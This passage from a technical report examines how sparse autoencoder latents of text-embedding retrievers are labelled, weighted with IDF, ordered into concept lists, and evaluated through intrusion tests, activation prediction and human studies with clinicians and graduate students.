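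Bouchacourt and Brison also made labels without a language model, using TF-IDF, which gives a term in a text a high weight if it occurs often there but rarely in the rest of the collection. They averaged these weights over a latent's top five passages and top five queries, and used the terms with the highest averages as the label. For one latent, this gave "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised", where "recognised" probably appears only because there were so few examples. For the same latent, MedGemma gave the topic "bone" and a sentence about bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and cells.

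Even so, a language model predicted activations about as well from the distinctive terms as from MedGemma's descriptions, and less well from the raw examples. So the small labeller added little to those terms, at least in medicine, where many concepts have their own vocabulary. This probably holds less well for latents that respond to a style or format, such as the one Park and colleagues' labeller called "Numbered listicle advice articles with practical guidance".

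### Better labellers and mixed latents

Some bad labels, probably including "wildcard", are the labeller's mistakes. Stronger models should make fewer of them, and most of the labellers in these studies were small models even at the time. But there is little direct evidence on how much a better labeller helps. O'Neill and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 as labellers on 50 latents. GPT-3.5 then predicted activations about equally well from either model's labels. The researchers suggest that predicting may be the harder part of the task. GPT-3.5 may also have been too weak to benefit from better labels.

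A labeller can also test its labels and revise them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that does this for SAEs on the internal activations of the language model Gemma 2. The agent proposes a label and writes two sets of test texts: some that should activate the latent, and near misses on related subjects that should not. Let $A$ be the share of the first set that activates the latent, and $B$ the share of near misses that do not. The score is their harmonic mean,

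$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

If a latent responds only to kidney stones, the label "kidney disease" would lower $A$, because many texts about kidney disease would not activate it. The label "kidney stones in children" would lower $B$, because texts about adults with kidney stones would also activate the latent. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, the score is 0.67. When a score is too low, the agent revises the label or gathers more evidence, for up to ten rounds.

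On 100 latents, this raised the score from 82.1% to 91.4%. SAGE, an earlier labelling agent, reached 78.3%, which is 3.8 points below the new agent's first drafts. When the new agent started from activations on single words in a short template instead of example texts, its score rose from 72.7% to 88.5%. These gains are substantial, but selection may account for part of them, because Liu and colleagues report the same score that guides the revisions and the agent keeps its best round. The gains also come from the whole process, so they don't show how much the near misses contribute on their own.

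A similar process should be possible for text embeddings, since anyone who can run the encoder can embed new test sentences, but labeling every latent this way would take a lot of compute. The agent used about 758,000 tokens per latent, although this includes an analysis of how each latent affects the model's output. At that rate, labeling all 24,576 latents in Park and colleagues' SAE would take about 19 billion tokens.

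No labeller can fix a latent whose active texts fall into unrelated groups. The most specific thing the Ajax sentences share is the name, so an ideal label would be something like "the name Ajax (football club, ship or Greek hero)". That label might predict the latent's activations very well, but a reader who sees it on a concept list still wouldn't know which of the three the text is about. Separating them would take a different SAE, perhaps with another $k$ or more latents, and even that might not work.

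The best way to tell a labelling mistake from a mixed latent is to read the top texts. If a person soon finds a better phrase, the labeller made a mistake. If the texts form two or three groups with only a word in common, the latent is mixed. The label alone may not show which it is. For example, "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" could come from a mixed latent, or from a labeller that gave too much weight to a few odd passages among many about autumn.

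## Which concepts are shown, and in what order

Once the latents have labels, someone has to decide which labels to show for a given text, and in what order. In Park and colleagues' main SAE, about 32 latents are active on an average text, and most readers will focus more on the first few than on the rest. The sorting rule therefore strongly influences what a text seems to be about.

### From activations to a list

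The lists that the six graduate students read came about in four steps:

1. The encoder computes a value for each of the 24,576 latents.
2. Every value below the fixed threshold becomes zero, and the latents that remain count as active.
3. Each remaining activation is multiplied by a factor that is large for rare latents and small for common ones.
4. The labels are sorted by the resulting scores and printed next to them.

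A list can also be cut after a few lines, as in the five-line table for the 1960s passage near the start of this report. The students seem to have seen longer lists. The example with 21 labels probably includes every latent that was active on the passage, because its last label has a score of 0.00 and a cut would have removed that label first.

The factor in the third step is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which search engines have long used to give less weight to common words. For a latent $i$ and a collection $D$ of passages, it is

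$$\text{idf}(i) = \log \frac{|D|}{1 + n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of passages on which the latent is active. If the logarithm is natural and the collection has 8.8 million passages, a latent that is active on a single passage has a factor of 15.3. One that is active on every passage has a factor of zero.

### The 1960s passage with and without weighting

Park and colleagues print both versions of the score for five of the latents that are active on the passage about incomes and prices in the 1960s. Dividing one score by the other gives the factor, and the formula then gives the approximate number of passages on which the latent is active:

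| Latent | Activation | Weighted score | Factor | Implied number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8983: Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 6.42 | 14,000 |
| 21047: Contexts of income-related financial and economic | 0.256 | 1.623 | 6.34 | 16,000 |
| 20216: 1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution | 0.296 | 1.583 | 5.35 | 42,000 |
| 3486: Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 1.77 | 1.5 million |
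| 8033: Definitions and concept distinctions in text | 4.943 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Nearly all |

For latent 8983, for example, the factor is $5.801 / 0.903 \approx 6.4$, and $8.8 \text{ million} / e^{6.42}$ is roughly 14,000.

The last column assumes a natural logarithm, since the formula has "log" with no base. With base 10, latent 8983 would be active on about two passages, which is hard to believe when the average latent is active on about 11,500. Base 2 would give about 100,000 passages, which is possible, but the natural logarithm is the usual choice in this kind of formula.

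The weighted score of latent 8033 rounds to zero, so the latent must be active on at least 99.9% of the passages. Its very general label fits a latent that is active this often.

### What the weighting hides

Park and colleagues keep every latent's direction at length one, so a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Latent 8033 adds a vector more than five times as long as latent 8983's and 19 times as long as latent 21047's, yet latent 8033 comes last on the weighted list and latent 21047 comes second.

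Unweighted activations show which concepts make up most of the vector. Readers are usually more interested in what sets the text apart, which the weighted scores show. An unweighted list would probably begin with something like "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" for a large share of the collection, which would not help anyone tell passages apart. But the weighted list no longer shows which concepts are largest in the embedding, so a reader who takes it for a summary of the vector will be misled.

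This matters for explaining search results if the activations of common latents vary enough between passages to affect the ranking. If latent 8033 had the same activation on every passage, it would add the same amount to every passage's score for a given query, and leaving it out would not change the ranking. But suppose its activation is 5 on passages that define a term and 3 on all others. If a query activates it at 2, the passages with definitions gain four points more than the others ($2 \times 5 - 2 \times 3$), which could easily decide the ranking. The latent's weighted score is zero in both cases, because IDF counts only whether a latent is active, not how strongly.

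Rare latents have the opposite problem, because the weighting boosts them the most even though their labels rest on the least evidence. A latent that is active on only two passages has a factor of 14.9, so an activation of 0.3 would give it a score of 4.5 and put it second on the 1960s list, with a label based on two examples.

The scores also depend on the collection. If the same passage, with the same embedding, were in an archive of economic history where latent 8983 was active on one passage in ten, the latent's factor would be 2.3 and its score would fall from 5.8 to 2.1.

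The students saw only weighted lists, so their results don't show how much the weighting helped them. The evidence for weighting comes from examples like the 1960s passage and from search experiments.

### Does better search justify the weighting?

Park and colleagues also use IDF in their BM25-style search on the latents, which puts activations in place of word counts. The score of a passage $p$ for a query $q$ is a sum over the latents that are active on both:

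$$s(q,p) = \sum_{i \in q \cap p} f_q(i)\, f_p(i)\, \text{idf}(i)$$

$$f_q(i) = \frac{z_{q,i}(1+k_2)}{z_{q,i}+k_2}, \qquad f_p(i) = \frac{z_{p,i}(1+k_1)}{z_{p,i}+k_1(1-b+b\,\ell_p)}$$

Here $z_{q,i}$ and $z_{p,i}$ are the activations, and $\ell_p$ is the passage's total activation divided by the average total. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $b$ are tuned and are unrelated to the number of active latents $k$.

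The two fractions limit the effect of large activations. With the constants chosen for $k = 32$ ($k_1 = 0.6$, $k_2 = 2.5$), raising a query activation from 1 to 5 raises $f_q$ from 1 to 2.33. The same increase in a passage activation raises $f_p$ from 1 to 1.43 if the passage has average total activation. The term with $b$ lowers $f_p$ for passages with a high total activation, much as BM25 lowers the scores of long documents.

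The comparison is with a plain product of activations, summed over the shared latents:

| Test | Formula, $k = 32$ | Product, $k = 32$ | Formula, $k = 128$ | Product, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 0.343 | 0.274 | 0.368 | 0.316 |
| MS MARCO, Recall@1000 | 0.954 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.934 |
| TREC 2019, NDCG@10 | 0.643 | 0.530 | 0.686 | 0.587 |
| TREC 2020, NDCG@10 | 0.593 | 0.494 | 0.634 | 0.562 |

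The formula is clearly better on every test. At $k = 32$, its MRR is also far above the 0.183 of ordinary word-based BM25. Its index takes up 0.57 GB, compared with 26 GB for SimLM's embeddings.

It is unclear how much of the improvement over the plain product, from 0.274 to 0.343, comes from IDF. Park and colleagues credit the improvement to IDF, but the plain product also lacks the limits on large activations and the adjustment for total activation. A fair test of IDF would keep both and set only the IDF factor to one.

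Clavié and colleagues found an even larger gap with their SAEs on token vectors. On five datasets, BM25 averaged an NDCG@10 of 0.582, against 0.381 for the plain product. This comparison also changes several things at once. They attribute the gap to the latents' frequencies roughly following Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. A few latents are extremely common and most are rare, which is the situation BM25 was designed for. But for SPLADE-v3, a retriever trained to assign useful weights to words, the plain product did better than BM25 (0.568 against 0.455).

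Removing the most common 1% of latents lowered NDCG@10 on MS MARCO by only 1.0%, but removing the top 5% lowered it by 4.7% and the top 10% by 8.3%. So the most common latents are nearly useless for search, but many other common latents carry useful information. This supports weighting latents gradually, as IDF does, over deleting the common ones, at least for token-level SAEs.

These experiments are decent evidence that raw activations exaggerate the importance of common latents when the goal is to find relevant passages. They don't show that a weighted list describes SimLM better, because they measured agreement with relevance judgements, not with SimLM's ranking. SimLM's own score contains no IDF factor, so the weighting could improve search results while making them less like those of SimLM, the retriever the list is supposed to explain.

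### Ordering by contribution or by difference

Activations and IDF describe one text at a time. To explain a search result, it makes more sense to look at the query and the passage together, and to sort the latents by how much they contribute to the score. If the score is a plain product of activations, the contribution of latent $i$ is

$$c_i(q,p) = z_{q,i}\, z_{p,i}.$$

A latent active on only one of the two texts contributes nothing, however strong it is. Cai and colleagues use a version of this rule to choose among the shared latents for their removal test, multiplying each latent's activation on the query by the sum of its activations on the document's own embedding and the three predicted versions.

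If the question is why one passage ranks above another, a large contribution can still be the wrong thing to show, because both passages may benefit from it equally. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026), which explains recommendations and not search results, subtracts each feature's contribution to one candidate from its contribution to the other. Positive values favour the first candidate and negative values the second. For search, the equivalent is

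$$\Delta_i = z_{q,i}\,(z_{A,i} - z_{B,i}).$$

Bouchacourt and Brison explain pairs of medical search results with the four latents that differ most. In their main text, they describe this as the difference in activation, but they list the latents in their two main examples in an order that fits the difference in contribution.

Extending the coffee example, again with invented values, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The query is still "Does coffee late in the day keep people awake?" Passage A explains how caffeine delays sleep by blocking adenosine, a substance that makes people drowsy. Passage B explains how to brew coffee.

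| Latent | Query | A | B | IDF | A's activation × IDF | Contribution to A's score | Difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explanatory prose | 0.2 | **4.0** | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| adenosine | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | **8.1** | 0 | 0 |
| coffee and tea | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 | **3.0** | −0.2 |
| sleep | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.2 | **1.2** |

Each rule puts a different latent first for passage A. Ranking by activation puts "explanatory prose" first because it is the largest part of the vector. IDF weighting puts "adenosine" first because it is rare in the collection, but it adds nothing to the score because the query doesn't activate it. "Coffee and tea" contributes most to passage A's score, but it contributes slightly more to passage B's. Only the difference rule puts "sleep" first, and "sleep" is the reason passage A outscores passage B by 5.0 to 4.0.

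For a retriever that ranks with the latents themselves, the contributions add up exactly to the scores, and the differences add up exactly to the gap between the scores. For SimLM, these sums are only approximate because of the reconstruction errors and overlapping directions described earlier. Cai and colleagues also note that when a latent's activation is zero, as for "prices" in the original coffee question, the embedding may still have a component in that latent's direction.

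Some evidence suggests that shared latents are the right ones to look at even when the retriever uses the original embeddings. In the removal test by Cai and colleagues, removing latents shared with the query lowered the average similarity on all seven datasets, while removing latents active only on the document raised it. A list sorted by activation or by IDF mixes the two kinds, so some of its top entries may be concepts that lower the passage's similarity to the query. But the test removed latents in groups, so it can't show that sorting by contribution ranks individual latents correctly.

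The students' lists were better suited to recognising a passage among nine random ones than to predicting which of two passages SimLM ranks higher. To recognise a passage, the students needed to know what sets it apart, which IDF weighting emphasises. To predict the ranking, they needed differences in contribution, but they got three separate lists of weighted activations. The printed example helps by highlighting the labels that a passage shares with the query, but the students had to combine the scores themselves. Multiplying the query's score by the passage's would count the IDF factor twice. This would inflate the contribution of a latent like 8983 about 41 times, while a latent that is active everywhere would still score zero.

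## Judging one concept at a time

A concept list is useful only if its latents respond to something recognisable and their labels describe what that is. Of the four tasks introduced earlier, the intrusion test checks the first condition for single latents, and activation prediction checks the second.

### Finding the intruder

The intrusion test comes from research on topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into groups of related words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace it to Chang and colleagues, who in 2009 asked people to find the word in a list that didn't belong to the topic. If people reliably pick "mortgage" out of "racket, umpire, mortgage, serve, volley", the other four words share a recognizable theme. If they can't find the intruder, the topic probably means little to a reader, even if the model fits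 the data well.

Park and colleagues used passages instead of words. As described earlier, GPT-4.1 mini had to find one random passage among the nine that activate a latent most strongly, and guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They ran the test on all four of their SAEs:

| Tested | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, $k = 32$ | 0.859 | 0.84 |
| Latents, $k = 48$ | 0.829 | 0.81 |
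| Latents, $k = 64$ | 0.808 | 0.79 |
| Latents, $k = 128$ | 0.764 | 0.74 |
| Raw SimLM dimensions | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last column is a rough estimate of $c$, the share of latents that are coherent. It assumes that the judge always finds the intruder when the other nine passages have something in common, and guesses when they don't. The accuracy is then $c + 0.1(1 - c)$, so an accuracy of 0.859 gives $c = 0.84$. The real judge surely makes some mistakes on coherent latents, so the true share could be higher.

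Accuracy falls steadily as $k$ rises, possibly because an SAE with room for 128 active latents can use some of them for small corrections to the vector that don't correspond to any subject a reader would recognise. Even at $k = 128$, the latents do far better than the raw dimensions.

The test is fairly easy because it uses only the strongest activations, and a random passage from a collection of 8.8 million is usually about something else. A latent for kidney stones would pass, but so would a latent for anything medical, and a shared word may be enough even if its meaning changes from passage to passage. So 86% is good evidence that the strongest passages of most latents have something in common, but weak evidence of how specific that common feature is. The judge never saw the labels, so the result is not evidence about them.

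### People looking for intruders

Paulo and Belrose took an intrusion test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs they had trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each item had four excerpts that activated the latent and one intruder that didn't, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The excerpts were 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens highlighted. In the intruder, they highlighted random tokens so that the highlighting wouldn't reveal the intruder.

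The human raters found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations, which most closely match the passages Park and colleagues used. Accuracy varied widely across latents. Raters scored above 80% on a third of them and below 30%, which is close to guessing, on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores ranked the latents in much the same order as the human scores did (a Spearman correlation of 0.85). On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. These three correlations are noisy because each latent had only three to five items.

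People mostly scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But some of the gap may come from memory. The model started afresh with every item, whereas a person might remember an earlier item about the same latent. The researchers shuffled the latents to limit this effect but couldn't rule it out.

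Absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest language model tested, was right only 27% of the time, but its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. A weak judge can therefore be somewhat useful for comparing latents even when its accuracy is almost no guide to how well a person would do.

If GPT-4.1 mini behaves like the stronger judges in this study, people would probably find Park and colleagues' intruders about as often as it did. But this prediction extrapolates from short, highlighted excerpts to sets of ten complete passages with no highlighting. A person might lose track or patience, which is less of a problem for a language model.

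### Predicting activations from the label

Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable without a short description if a person intuitively grasps what the activating texts share. This seems right for research on latents, but users of a search engine won't study nine passages for every line of a concept list. They have to understand each concept from its label alone, and activation prediction tests whether people can.

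In O'Neill and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini received a latent's label and one abstract at a time, and rated its confidence that the abstract activated the latent from −1 (certainly not) to +1 (certainly). For each latent, it rated three random abstracts that activated the latent and three that didn't. The latent's score is the Pearson correlation between these ratings and the correct answers, coded as +1 or −1. The score is 1 if the ratings match the correct answers perfectly and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

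The median correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine learning abstracts and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics abstracts, depending on the SAE. Each latent was tested on six texts, so a judge that is always fully confident and gets five right scores 0.71. With four right, it scores 0.45 if both mistakes are false positives or both are false negatives, and 0.33 if there is one of each. The median for machine learning was therefore about what a judge would score with one fully confident mistake in six, and the median for astrophysics was better than that.

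A higher score doesn't always mean a better SAE. The correlations rose as O'Neill and colleagues made the SAEs smaller and allowed fewer active latents. They think this is because smaller SAEs learn coarser concepts, which are easier to identify. The label "galaxies" is easier to apply than a label for one method of measuring how fast galaxies rotate, but it is less informative. Using random inactive texts also favours broad concepts in this test, as it does in the intrusion test, because those texts rarely come close to matching the concept.

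Bouchacourt and Brison also used up to three positive and three negative texts per latent. They counted a text as positive only if the latent was among the 20 strongest on that text, and as negative if the latent was inactive. Their SAE allows 64 active latents per text, so they left out the weaker two thirds. They also excluded the texts used to write the label and all other passages from the same articles, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising an article. MedGemma 4B, which had also written the labels, estimated the probability that the latent was active on each text.

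They also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores one. These are the averages over latents for CURE, the collection on which they trained the SAE and wrote the labels:

| What the judge read | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma's topic, description and keywords | 0.440 | 0.739 |
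| Distinctive terms (TF-IDF) | 0.439 | 0.732 |
| Example texts | 0.308 | 0.665 |

The labels clearly carry some information, but MedGemma still gave the wrong text the higher estimate in about a quarter of the pairs. The scores were lower on the five collections that the SAE hadn't seen. The latents again did better than the dimensions of the original BGE embeddings, which had a correlation of 0.210 when MedGemma labelled them in the same way. The correlation was 0.317 for the comparison network without sparsity or extra latents, so training on relevance labels may account for part of the improvement over the raw embeddings. The sparse latents also did better than this network.

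MedGemma gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of cases, although the test aimed for equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The instructions may have encouraged these low probabilities by stating that only a small set of latents is active on any one text. That is true in general (64 out of 3,072, or about 2%) but misleading for this test. Correlation and AUROC are sensible measures here because they don't require the probabilities to be accurate, only higher for positive texts than for negative ones.

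The studies differ too much to show that the medical labels are much worse than those of O'Neill and colleagues. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the earlier labels, and both are probably much stronger than a model with four billion parameters. The texts differ too. An abstract summarises a whole paper, so its subject is usually clear, whereas many CURE texts are excerpts from the middle of an article.

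### Five clinicians read the labels

Bouchacourt and Brison gave this task to five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the researchers' employer. The researchers randomly selected 30 of the 60 latents with the highest interpretability scores and used 30 passages, one per latent, of which 15 were positive and 15 negative. Each clinician worked alone, reading a latent's generated description and an excerpt from the passage, then rating whether the latent would be active from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). In the automated version, an excerpt is the first 1,000 characters of a text, and the same apparently applies to the clinicians' excerpts.

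The "bone" latent mentioned earlier illustrates the task, though it may not have been in the sample. A clinician would probably give a 3 or 4 to a passage explaining how physical activity maintains bone mass, and would give a 1 to a passage about retinoids for acne.

The researchers averaged the five ratings for each passage. The averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. Their AUROC was 0.92, which means they put about 207 of the 225 possible pairs of one positive and one negative passage in the right order. As a group, the experts classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly and mistook three positive passages for negative ones.

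This is a good result, but it is uncertain because the sample is small. An approximate 95% interval (by Wilson's method) for 27 correct answers out of 30 runs from 74% to 97%. It accounts only for chance in which passages and latents of this kind were sampled, not for the possibility that five other clinicians would have answered differently. For the positive passages alone, with 12 correct out of 15, the interval runs from 55% to 93%.

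The panel made no false positives on 15 passages, but it would have had a 46% chance of this result even if its true false positive rate were 5%. That rate would hardly matter in a balanced test, but it matters in ordinary text because a latent in this SAE is active on only about 2% of texts. Among 1,000 ordinary texts, about 21 would activate it. If readers recognised 80% of those and wrongly accepted 5% of the rest, they would accept 17 active texts and 49 inactive ones, so most of the texts they accepted would not activate the latent. We can't tell from this study whether this happens, because distinguishing a 5% rate from zero would take many more negative passages.

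A single clinician might also do worse than the panel. If each expert were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the five would be right 90% of the time. But their mistakes are probably not independent, since a misleading description would mislead everyone, so a typical expert's accuracy could well be closer to the panel's. Bouchacourt and Brison report neither individual accuracies nor how often the experts agreed.

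The three missed passages would be worth reading. A label may have been too narrow to cover the passage, or the latent may have responded to a minor theme that the experts overlooked. If the excerpts were cut at 1,000 characters, the relevant words may also have come after the cut.

### Why 0.81 can't be compared with 0.44

The gap between the clinicians' score of 0.81 and MedGemma's 0.44 on what looks like the same task doesn't show that people understand the labels about twice as well as the model, mainly because of how the researchers chose the latents. MedGemma's 0.44 is an average over the latents it could score, up to 2,379 of them, while the clinicians saw latents from the best 60, or the top 2.5%. If the interpretability score used to select these 60 is the one from activation prediction, MedGemma must itself have done very well on them. Each score was based on at most six texts,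 so many of the 60 may have had a nearly perfect correlation.

Selection of this kind also puts some latents at the top by luck, because the few texts in the test happened to be easy, rather than because their labels are good. If the clinicians' passages came from the same test texts, the same luck would make the result too high even as an estimate for the best 60 latents.

The clinicians' score is also based on the average of five people's answers, whereas MedGemma answered once. Averaging removes some individual errors and makes the four-point scale much finer.

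Finally, the two correlations are different quantities. The one for MedGemma comes from computing a correlation for each latent and then averaging. With a single passage per latent, this is impossible for the clinicians, so their correlation pools all 30 passages. The difference can be large. Suppose that a judge gives the following probabilities:

| Latent | Active text | Inactive text |
|---|---|---|
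| A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Within each latent, the active text gets the higher probability, so both correlations equal one, and so does their average. Pooling the four texts lowers the correlation to 0.32, because the inactive text for B gets a much higher probability than the active text for A. With other numbers, pooling can raise the correlation.

An easy way to compare MedGemma fairly with the clinicians would be to have it judge the same 30 passages and to compute its correlation in the same way. The study shows only that people can use the best labels. Finding out how well people understand the labels in general would require the clinicians to judge a random sample of all the latents.

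### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Thousands of labels need testing and clinicians' time is expensive, so most tests of this kind will keep using judge models. Park and colleagues themselves warn that these models are sensitive to prompt wording and reason inconsistently, which limits how far we can rely on them.

The results of Bouchacourt and Brison show how much the judge can matter. They gave the same labels and texts from CURE to two other small models:

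| Judge | MedGemma's labels | Distinctive terms | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.482 | 0.453 | 0.372 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.308 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.360 | 0.373 | 0.382 |

The labels are identical in all three rows, yet their score ranges from 0.36 to 0.48. With Qwen as the judge, the example texts score slightly higher than the labels, the reverse of the result with the other two judges. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3, so the first two judges may have an advantage in reading labels that one of them wrote. Qwen may also just be worse at applying a description. A low score could be due to the latent, the label or the judge, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

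Two studies from 2026 compared judge models with people more directly, though the latents came from language models. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a new way of training SAEs and used activation prediction to compare it with other methods. To check their judge, GPT-5-mini, they recruited three annotators at a university, who each worked on 30 latents from SAEs for the language model Gemma 2. For each latent, an annotator read texts with the activating words highlighted, wrote an explanation, and then predicted whether the latent would be active on each of 15 new texts, for a total of 450 predictions per person.

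The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. But when Jin and colleagues turned the predictions into a score for each latent, the average correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74:

| Annotator | Matching predictions | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |

Annotator 3 disagreed with the model on about 11 predictions and annotator 1 on about 10, yet annotator 3 has a clearly higher correlation, so the two columns evidently measure different things.

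A latent's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct. The average score for these kinds of SAE is about 0.92, or just under 14 out of 15, so most latents probably have similar scores close to the maximum. A single disagreement changes a latent's score by 1/15, which is enough to change its rank.

In an example with ten latents and 15 predictions for each, the model gets all 15 right on five latents and 14 right on the other five. A person disagrees with it on only four of the 150 predictions, so they match 97.3% of the time. In two of the four, the person is wrong, and so scores 14 on two latents where the model scored 15. In the other two, the person is right, and so scores 15 on two latents where the model scored 14. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then just 0.20. If we add an eleventh latent that makes no sense to either of them, on which they give the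 same answers and both score 8, the share of matching predictions hardly changes (97.6%), but the correlation rises to 0.95.

A high match rate can therefore occur with a moderate correlation when most latents are about equally good. The judge can then replace a person on single predictions, and it can probably distinguish a good latent from a very bad one, but it is much less reliable for comparing two good latents.

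The match rate also depends on how many of the texts are inactive. If 90% were, two judges who said "active" at random 10% of the time would agree on 82% of the texts. The real agreement is well above this, but less impressive than it sounds. The results show that people and models who study the same examples make nearly the same predictions. Because the annotators wrote their own explanations, they are little evidence of how well people understand labels written by a model.

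Liu and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two researchers who had experience with SAEs. The question was whether an explanation plausibly linked the texts that activate a latent to the latent's effect on the model's output, not whether it predicted activations. The researchers rated 40 latents on a five-point scale, without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's. When a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass, the judge agreed with one researcher on 38 latents and with the other on 37. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37.

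On this task, the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is as much as one can reasonably expect of a substitute. A different model might not have. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat the ratings on a larger set of 250 latents, it agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 80% of the passes and failures. The two sets of latents differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a check against people applies only to the model that was checked.

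It is unclear how much of this applies to text embeddings. In the studies by Jin and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, raters could see which tokens activated a latent. With text embeddings they can't, and the latent may be responding to a secondary theme or the style of the writing. People and models could easily disagree more in such cases, and in medicine the disagreement might depend on how much the judge knows about the subject. A natural first check would be to compare the clinicians' ratings of their 30 passages with MedGemma's estimates, but Bouchacourt and Brison report no such comparison.

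## Recognising a passage from its concept list

Users of a search engine would normally see a whole list of concepts, so good labels can make up for bad ones. Park and colleagues tested whether students could tell which passage such a list describes. The students nearly always could, but the labels don't have to be as good for this task as the result suggests.

### Six students and 600 passages

Park and colleagues drew 600 random passages from MS MARCO and made a concept list for each, with IDF-weighted scores next to the labels. They mixed each passage with nine other random ones and asked six graduate students to pick the one that matched the list. The students were right 94.3% of the time (about 566 of the 600 cases), compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

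The 95% sampling margin is about two points either way ($1.96 \times \sqrt{0.943 \times 0.057 / 600} \approx 0.019$). This covers the random choice of passages but not the choice of students. If individual accuracies had ranged from, say, 87% to 99%, the margin for machine learning students in general would be closer to five points, which would still leave the result far above guessing.

The paper doesn't report each student's accuracy or how the students divided the work. In the ranking task, Park and colleagues divided 600 questions among six students, so each list here probably went to only one student too. If so, nobody can calculate how often the students agreed.

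Knowing how often students agree would help explain the 34 or so mistakes. If several students fail on the same list, the list is probably bad, but if only one does, that student may have been careless. *ProxAnn* (2025), a study of how people judge topic models, recruited at least four annotators per topic. It similarly distinguishes disagreement caused by incoherent topics from disagreement caused by a poorly defined task.

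Raters can also agree that a set of labels is mostly good but agree much less on which ones are good. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced clinicians rated 30 SAE labels on a five-point scale. Each clinician's average rating was between 4.07 and 4.40. But their agreement on individual labels, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

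GPT-4.1 mini wrote the labels from MS MARCO passages, so a target in the passage study could be one of the examples used to write a label on that target's list. This overlap is a minor flaw. With 30 examples for each of 24,576 latents, at most 8% of the collection served as examples, which would be about 50 of the 600 targets. Even if the students got all 50 right because of the overlap, they would still have been right on 94% of the others.

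A bigger problem is that no one did the same task with another kind of list, so we don't know whether a few words copied from the passage would have worked just as well.

### A list with many wrong labels

Park and colleagues show one item from the study in a figure. The candidate passages are about volcanoes, the side effects of medicines, becoming a certified safety professional, calories in pizza, credit checks and deposits, a video game character called Jake, and the city of San Jose. Another is a fragment of a web page that lists questions such as "How to cure bad sunburn on your forehead", along with others about a swollen penis, a swollen foreskin, typhoid, and the cosmetic filler Restylane.

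The figure leaves out some of the candidates and doesn't mark the answer, but the list of questions is almost certainly the target. The concept list has 21 labels, shortened here and grouped by how well they fit those questions. The grouping is a reader's judgement and does not come from the paper:

| Fit | Labels and scores | Number | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | forehead (3.15), medical treatment lists (1.79), physical enlargement (1.75), what durations depend on (1.35), numbered advice lists (1.09) | 5 | 29% |
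| Partial | penis size (2.61), technical how-to queries (2.04), an ambiguous term for a band, contracts and medicine (1.72), "-oid" words (1.44), acne treatment (1.15) | 5 | 29% |
| None | bearded dragons and beards (1.59), Reston (1.54), descriptions of places (1.52), heartburn in pregnancy (1.51), llamas (1.44), foreclosure (1.43), extending limits (1.09), healthcare salaries (0.99) | 8 | 36% |
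| Too general to tell | factual content (1.18), descriptive prose (0.79), definitions (0.00) | 3 | 6% |

Other readers might classify a few of these labels differently. For example, the ambiguous term is probably "cure", and a reader who works that out might call that label a good fit. But it's hard to see how llamas or foreclosure could describe this passage, whatever activated their latents. The spelling of "Restylane" may have activated the latent for Reston.

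The scores help somewhat, since the six highest-scoring labels all fit at least partly. Further down the list, the scores don't show which labels fit. "Bearded dragons" scores higher than "what durations depend on", although two of the questions are about how long a cure takes and none mentions a reptile. The list also has no label for sunburn, and the only label related to typhoid is about words that end in "-oid".

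Despite all this, the item is easy. Only one of the printed candidates mentions a forehead, so a student could answer from the first label alone. The wrong labels do little harm because they don't all point to the same passage. The two about places fit the San Jose passage, foreclosure is loosely related to the passage about deposits, and llamas and bearded dragons fit none of the candidates.

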